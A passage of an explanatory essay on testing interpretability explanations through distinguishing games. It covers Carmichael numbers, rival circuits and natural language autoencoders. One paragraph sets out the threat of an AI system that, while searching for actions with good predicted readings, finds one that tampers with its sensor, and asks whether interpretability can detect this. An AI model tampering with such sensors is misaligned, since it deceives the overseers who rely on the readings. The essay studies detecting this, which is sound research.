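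The experiment would be easier with a circuit, because researchers can generate unlimited answers from both the circuit and the full network. They would train the discriminator on prompts and sampled tokens, then measure its accuracy on new prompts. After allowing for sampling error, its advantage on the new prompts would be a lower limit on the largest advantage any discriminator in the class can achieve, and the KL divergence gives an upper limit. For the greater-than circuit with matched inputs, the upper limit is 0.2. If a discriminator reached 0.15, researchers would know the largest possible advantage to within 0.05. If it reached only 0.01, they would still have to find out whether the circuit matched the network that closely or the discriminator had missed a difference between them.

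## What an indistinguishable explanation can still get wrong

Suppose an explanation is indistinguishable from the target network for a stated class of tests. Anyone whose procedure belongs to that class can then rely on the explanation's predictions. But the explanation may still describe the wrong mechanism, and other explanations that contradict it may predict just as well. Its sentences may be false, or it may be too complicated for anyone to follow.

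### Right answers for the wrong reason

In ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, Paul Christiano uses an example from number theory. The Fermat test checks whether a whole number n is prime. It picks a random number a below n, divides aⁿ by n, and outputs "pass" if the remainder is a. Every prime passes. Most composite numbers fail, and repeating the test with other values of a catches nearly all the rest. But a few composites, called Carmichael numbers, pass for every a.

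The smallest of them is 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17. If p is prime and does not divide a, then a^(p−1) leaves a remainder of 1 after division by p. For 3, 11 and 17, p − 1 is 2, 10 and 16, which all divide 560. So a⁵⁶⁰ leaves a remainder of 1 for each of these primes that does not divide a, and a⁵⁶¹ leaves the same remainder as a. If one of the primes does divide a, both remainders are 0. Since a⁵⁶¹ and a leave the same remainder for all three primes, they also do for 561, which therefore passes only because p − 1 happens to divide 560 for each of its prime factors.

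Suppose a network has learned to run the Fermat test with many values of a, and someone explains that a number passes because it is prime. The simulator h answers "pass" exactly when n is prime. Below one billion there are about 51 million primes and only 646 Carmichael numbers, so a distinguisher that receives a random number in that range has an advantage of less than 0.000001, and the explanation passes a test on random inputs at any realistic tolerance.

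A better primality test, Miller–Rabin, exposes the mistake. It relies on the fact that, modulo a prime n, only 1 and n − 1 have a square equal to 1. Dividing 2⁵⁶⁰ or 2²⁸⁰ by 561 leaves a remainder of 1, but dividing 2¹⁴⁰ by 561 leaves 67. Since 67² = 8 × 561 + 1, 67 is an extra square root of 1 modulo 561, so 561 can't be prime. A distinguisher that contains this test can recognise a composite number that the network has accepted as prime.

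The distinguisher still has to receive a Carmichael number, which becomes much more likely when someone uses the network to search. Suppose an engineer wants a large prime with some additional property and keeps whatever the network passes. If the property is rare among primes but common among composites, the search may return a Carmichael number. In the extreme case, the engineer searches for a multiple of 3 greater than 3. No such number is prime, so anything the search returns is almost certainly a Carmichael number. The network outputs "pass" on Carmichael numbers and the simulator outputs "fail", so a distinguisher that receives them has an advantage of 1.

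Christiano is concerned about the sensor that reports that all is well. A prime number corresponds to all really being well, and a Carmichael number corresponds to tampering. An AI system that searches for actions with good predicted readings might find one that tampers with the sensor, just as the engineer found 561. He argues that if no efficient procedure can tell the two cases apart, then understanding the model cannot reveal the difference, whatever "understanding" means. Interpretability might still uncover a test that ordinary training would miss, if one exists.

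ARC hoped that for any two sufficiently distinct mechanisms, some efficient test can tell them apart. Christiano knew of no counterexample, but he gave only about a 20% chance that some precise version of this claim is true and strong enough to rule out undetected tampering. The claim would cover every possible program, including those of number theory, so a failure to find counterexamples is weak evidence for it. Counterexamples are also hard to recognise because nobody has said exactly what makes two mechanisms distinct. Even if a test exists, people may not know how to find it. Mathematicians knew Fermat's theorem for more than 300 years before they found fast tests that catch Carmichael numbers, in the 1970s, and Christiano saw no obvious way to automatically derive a better test from the Fermat test.

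Cognitive scientists have long distinguished producing the same outputs from using the same algorithm. In *Computation and Cognition* (1984), Zenon Pylyshyn called a computer model weakly equivalent to a mental process if it gave the same outputs for the same inputs, and strongly equivalent if it also went through the same steps. He treated reaction times as one kind of evidence about these steps. For example, someone who multiplies by repeated addition needs far longer for 7 × 90 than for 7 × 9, while someone who uses long multiplication hardly slows down.

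A distinguisher that sees only inputs and answers tests weak equivalence. Timing adds little for a transformer, because it does roughly the same amount of computation for every token of a given context. Researchers therefore have to look inside the network, as He and colleagues did to distinguish a recurrent network from a feed-forward one with the same output.

The best reply is that a wrong account of the mechanism harms someone only if it leads to a wrong prediction on some input or under some intervention, and the test's designer can then add that input or intervention to the game. This works for the Fermat test today, but before the 1970s it would not have helped someone who had a large Carmichael number and no fast way to recognise it.

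### Rival explanations that fit equally well

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, describe two research groups that studied the same algorithmic task and produced two explanations of the same model. Both explanations seemed valid, but their proposed mechanisms were inconsistent with each other.

To find out how common such rivals are, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, used networks small enough for an exhaustive search. They call an explanation "identifiable" if it is the only one that meets the stated standard. The term comes from statistics, where it describes parameters that the data determine uniquely.

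The main example from Méloux and colleagues is a network with two hidden layers of three units each. It computes XOR, which is 1 when two input bits differ and 0 otherwise. They ran every possible circuit with the rest of the network deleted and found 85 that made no mistakes. They then looked for ways to read each circuit as logic gates that matched its units' activations. Each circuit had 535.8 valid readings on average, for a total of 45,543. Readings can differ in their intermediate steps, since XOR can be computed as "at least one bit is 1, but not both" or as "the first bit is 1 and the second is 0, or the reverse".

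They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for places in the network that behaved like its intermediate steps under interchange interventions. They tested only two algorithms but found 159 ways to match one to the network with perfect accuracy, and each algorithm had at least one such match. Adding these interventions to the game therefore doesn't guarantee a unique explanation.

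When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and that of perfect matches from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit reading. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but the decrease stopped at about four gates. They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

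These counts somewhat overstate the disagreement. Méloux and colleagues treat the same algorithm in two different places as two incompatible explanations, but a network can contain both copies. All 85 circuits can each be enough to produce the answers. The explanations conflict when each is meant to describe the steps that actually produce the answer. Nobody can exhaustively search a large language model, so we don't know how many such conflicts arise there.

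Méloux and colleagues discuss the pragmatic reply that an explanation doesn't have to be unique if it lets people predict and control the network. Researchers have used this reply to defend a method for finding what in a network corresponds to a proposed variable. Critics argued that the method's interventions could activate normally dormant pathways and so misrepresent the mechanism. Its defenders answered that the resulting explanations still predicted the network's behaviour and allowed people to change it.

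Indistinguishability makes this reply precise. If h₁ and h₂ are both within ε of the target network for every distinguisher D in a class, then the probabilities that D outputs 1 on the two simulators differ by at most 2ε. A user whose procedure is in the class therefore gets nearly the same verdicts from either explanation. The same holds for someone who edits the network, if the class includes the edits. The two explanations may lead someone to change different units, but each correctly predicts the effect of the change it leads to.

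That doesn't satisfy someone who wants to know which account is true. One could choose the simplest explanation, but Méloux and colleagues doubt that having one extra unit is a good reason to reject an entirely different account. Simplicity also didn't single out one explanation in their experiments.

Some apparent rivals might also be the same explanation in different forms. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) propose that two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Under this rule, two readings that both fit the XOR network are equivalent only if they also fit all the same other networks.

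Sun and Toneva turn this principle into a test of whether two networks, A and B, share an interpretation, even if nobody knows what the interpretation is:

1. Make variants of A and of B by changing components outside the circuit for the task, which should leave the interpretation the same.
2. Compare the internal activations of two variants of A with those of a variant of B, by measuring how well a linear transformation can turn one set of activations into another.
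3. Record whether the variant of A is closer to the other variant of A or to the variant of B, then do the same starting from B.
4. Repeat many times. The score, which they call congruity, is 1 if the networks' own variants are closer exactly half the time and 0 if they always are.

This is a distinguishing game in which the only permitted evidence is the similarity of activations. To check it, Sun and Toneva wrote six algorithms that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each of 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and two count its elements. Sun and Toneva built 100 transformers for each algorithm, all at least 96% accurate. Congruity was high between transformers with the same algorithm, but averaged 0.43 among the different sorting algorithms and only 0.01 between sorting and counting.

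Sun and Toneva then applied the test to language models on the indirect-object task. Earlier researchers had found one circuit in two GPT-2 models and a different one in the Pythia models, a family that ranges from millions to billions of parameters. Congruity averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. If a small model and a large one share an interpretation, researchers could study the small one and apply the result to the large one. But two of the Pythia models were unexpectedly similar to GPT-2 models, and Sun and Toneva don't know why. The method also needs a circuit to begin with, so a mistake in that circuit could produce variants that don't share the original's interpretation.

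### Sentences that identify without explaining

An explanation in words can support accurate predictions even when some of its sentences are false. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a method developed at Anthropic that shows how this can happen. A natural language autoencoder has two parts, both adapted from the language model under study. The verbalizer receives an internal activation v, which is a list of numbers, and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The reconstructor estimates v from that text alone.

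Training begins with summaries by another model, Claude Opus 4.5, which reads pieces of text and describes what a language model might use to predict the next word. The verbalizer learns to produce these summaries from activations, and the reconstructor learns the reverse. The two then train together. The reconstructor learns to reduce the squared distance between the activation v and its reconstruction v̂, and the verbalizer gets a higher reward when that distance is smaller. A penalty keeps the verbalizer's writing close to its initial style, because accurate reconstruction doesn't require readable text.

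Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

1 − E‖v − v̂‖² / E‖v − v̄‖²,

where v̄ is the average activation. Always guessing the average gives a score of 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1. The summaries alone typically gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4. After joint training, the autoencoders for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

To test such an explanation in the distinguishing game, researchers could replace v with v̂ in the network and let the computation finish, which would give a simulator h. The reconstruction score does not reliably predict whether h would pass, because *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) reports that better reconstruction of activations does not necessarily lead to better reconstruction of behaviour.

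Even if h did pass, the text could be false, because the score measures how well the text identifies a state, not whether it correctly describes what the state does. Šekrst and Geld give the example of a description with two parts. The first part is that a state responds to apologetic words such as "sorry", and the second is that this state is the model's decision to break bad news gently. The first part may be enough for the reconstructor to produce the right activation. If so, deleting the second part doesn't lower the score. Replacing it with a false claim, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, changes the score only as far as the new words move the reconstructed vector.

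Reconstruction can depend very little on whether an explanation is true. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes an experiment from the summer of 2026 that trained two autoencoders for Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small language model. One started from ordinary summaries, and the other from summaries that Claude had deliberately filled with false statements. Their final reconstruction scores were similar, at 0.70 and 0.68, but a judge found 7.6% of the first autoencoder's claims about the text plausible and only 0.7% of the second's.

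One likely reason is that both autoencoders usually described the last token correctly, and that part of a description accounts for most of the score. A version trained on only the final paragraph of each summary scored 0.67. Training removes some useless material. When the researchers added a sentence about destroying Carthage to every summary, training removed it from the descriptions in under 100 rounds. But that sentence carried no information about the activation because it was always the same, whereas a false statement that varies with the text can carry a lot.

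Larger models give better but still unreliable results. For Claude Opus 4.6, 64% of the autoencoder's claims about a text's theme were plausible, compared with 24% of its claims about details. The autoencoder's reconstruction score was 0.61, lower than that of either Qwen autoencoder.

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether the reconstructor itself can tell true descriptions from false ones. The reconstructor turned two descriptions into activations, and the one whose activation was closer to the real one was selected. The autoencoder's own description was selected over descriptions of activations from other conversations in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative was the same description with one claim made false, the original was selected only 60.2% of the time. With 35 comparisons and a standard error of 6.7 percentage points, that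 could be chance. The test relies on the original description being true, but some of the changed claims may have been false already, which would make the two versions harder to tell apart.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues state many of these limits themselves. They found that false claims about the text stayed about equally common throughout training. They recommend reading descriptions for themes, giving more weight to claims that recur at several tokens, and confirming hypotheses by other methods. They also warn that the verbalizer, as a full language model, may infer things that the activation doesn't contain. Deleting true claims from a description harmed reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to use for checking individual claims. This test covered only claims about the text, not about what the model was doing with it.

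Their steering checks come closer to testing a description's claims about the model. In one, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The description of the activation at the line break suggested that the model planned to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, along with related words, ran the reconstructor on both versions, and added the scaled difference between the two vectors to the model's activation. The model then ended the couplet with the new rhyme about half the time, but replacing the activation with the reconstruction from the edited description had no such effect on this model.

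In the other check, a system prompt offered a reward for even numbers while the user asked for an odd one. The model almost always gave an even number. After the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and applied the resulting vector, the model gave odd numbers much more often, a larger effect than a random vector had. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the description captured what the model believed about the reward, but note that the behaviour is fragile and did not recur through Anthropic's public interface.

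Šekrst and Geld accept that these checks show the state affects the output. But they argue that the state might be a belief, a record of the instructions or a tendency towards certain answers, and that all three would respond to the edit in the same way. To tell these apart, a distinguisher would need another intervention, one for which the three accounts predict different outcomes.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, directly tested whether the descriptions help predict behaviour. They looked for surprising behaviour in ordinary conversations and measured how it changed when they edited the prompt. In one case, a model misread a short function in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after they renamed the parameters "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". They then asked an AI agent to predict the effects of such edits, either from the conversation alone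 or with an interpretability tool as well. A fair test of an explanation in words requires this comparison with and without the description. None of the three tools they tried, including natural language autoencoders, improved the predictions. The descriptions usually mentioned both the feature that mattered and the behaviour, but explicitly stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that had an effect.

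The descriptions are useful for other purposes. When early versions of Opus 4.6 answered some English prompts in Russian, the descriptions suggested that the model represented the user as a Russian speaker. That led Anthropic's researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the answers. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) asked a small model to identify the native language of an essay's writer, among other attributes. The model usually did better when given descriptions of its own activations than when given the essay.

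Bazzani and Mossing also tried to make the descriptions more truthful by rewarding claims that a judge could confirm from the text and penalising false ones. Fifty rounds of this at the end of training made the claims substantially more accurate, but doing it throughout training made the descriptions vague, which is an easy way to avoid false claims. Long training also improved reconstruction while making the descriptions less useful for some tasks. The judge can check claims about the text against the text itself, but there is no comparable reference for checking claims about the model's purposes.

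Šekrst and Geld propose separating the part of a description that identifies a state from the part that describes its role, then editing the second part. If the reconstruction doesn't change, the score gives that part no support, and researchers should mark it as unverified. If it does change, they can steer the model with the difference between the two reconstructions and see whether it behaves as the edited sentence implies. A distinguisher can then test individual clauses as predictions. The standard of evidence should also depend on how the explanation will be used. A hunch about where to look next needs little support, but a finding in a safety audit should first pass an intervention check.

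### The network as its own explanation

The easiest way to pass the distinguishing game is to offer a copy of the target network as the explanation. Like the full record of a network's computation, the copy gives no distinguisher an advantage, even one that can intervene, so making the test harder can't exclude it. The copy also has the right mechanism and contains no false sentences. Its only fault is that its owner understands the network no better than before.

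A simulator can also be hard to understand even when it isn't a copy of the network. The regularity lemma, for example, produces simulators that are long weighted sums of tests. If people need to be able to understand the explanation, that requirement has to be imposed separately from the distinguishing game.

A limit on length is the simplest such requirement. At 16 bits per parameter, the weights of GPT-2 small take about 2 billion bits, so a limit of 100,000 bits, about a few pages of text, would exclude them. But a short explanation isn't necessarily clear. The Fermat test fits on one line, but it's hard to see from that line that 561 passes.

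Length can also be measured in more than one way. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish the number of entities an explanation mentions, the number of bits needed to write it down given what the reader already knows, and the length of the shortest program that generates it. They warn that different measures may rank explanations differently. By the first measure, "the output is whatever this network computes" is very simple because it mentions only one entity. A limit on length therefore has to count everything the reader needs to make a prediction.

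Another remedy is to have a person run the simulator. The person studies the explanation, then has a fixed time to predict the network's answers to new inputs. The weights of GPT-2 small would fail this test, because predicting one token takes about 250 million arithmetic operations, which would take a person about eight years at one per second. The results depend on who the person is and how much time they have. A patient person could also follow a list of rules correctly without seeing why they work. If a language model takes the person's place, a good score shows only that that model can use the explanation.

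Philosophers of science have proposed other conditions. According to Ayonrinde and Jaburi, a valid explanation in mechanistic interpretability must concern the network itself, refer to things that exist inside it, trace a step-by-step causal chain, and make predictions that could turn out false. These conditions exclude a surrogate that copies only the network's outputs, as well as descriptions of states that don't exist. But they don't rule out copying the network's computation, because a full record of it seems to meet all four.

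To choose between valid explanations, Ayonrinde and Jaburi rely on further virtues, above all simplicity, success on new data, and being hard to vary. An explanation E is hard to vary if no small edit improves

log Acc(E) − k(E),

where Acc(E) is the probability that E gives to the observed data, and k(E) is a measure of its complexity. A copy of a trained network would probably fail this condition, since researchers can often round or delete some weights with almost no effect on the outputs. Each such edit makes the explanation simpler at little cost in accuracy.

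The formula can also compare a copy with a short explanation, but which one scores higher depends on the amount of data. Suppose the copy takes 2 billion bits, while the short explanation takes 1,000 bits but loses an average of 0.01 bits of log-probability per answer compared with the copy. The short explanation scores higher until there are about 200 billion answers, and after that the copy scores higher. Anyone who wants an explanation that people can read therefore needs a fixed limit on length as well as a trade-off between length and accuracy.

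With a fixed limit, there may be no explanation that passes. The hash functions that Trevisan and colleagues used have no small simulator that fools somewhat larger tests, and parts of a language model's behaviour may not have one either. Researchers would then have to raise the tolerance, remove some tests from the class or explain less of the network's behaviour. One page might explain how GPT-2 small chooses between "is" and "are" in a fixed set of sentences, even if no page could explain everything else it writes.
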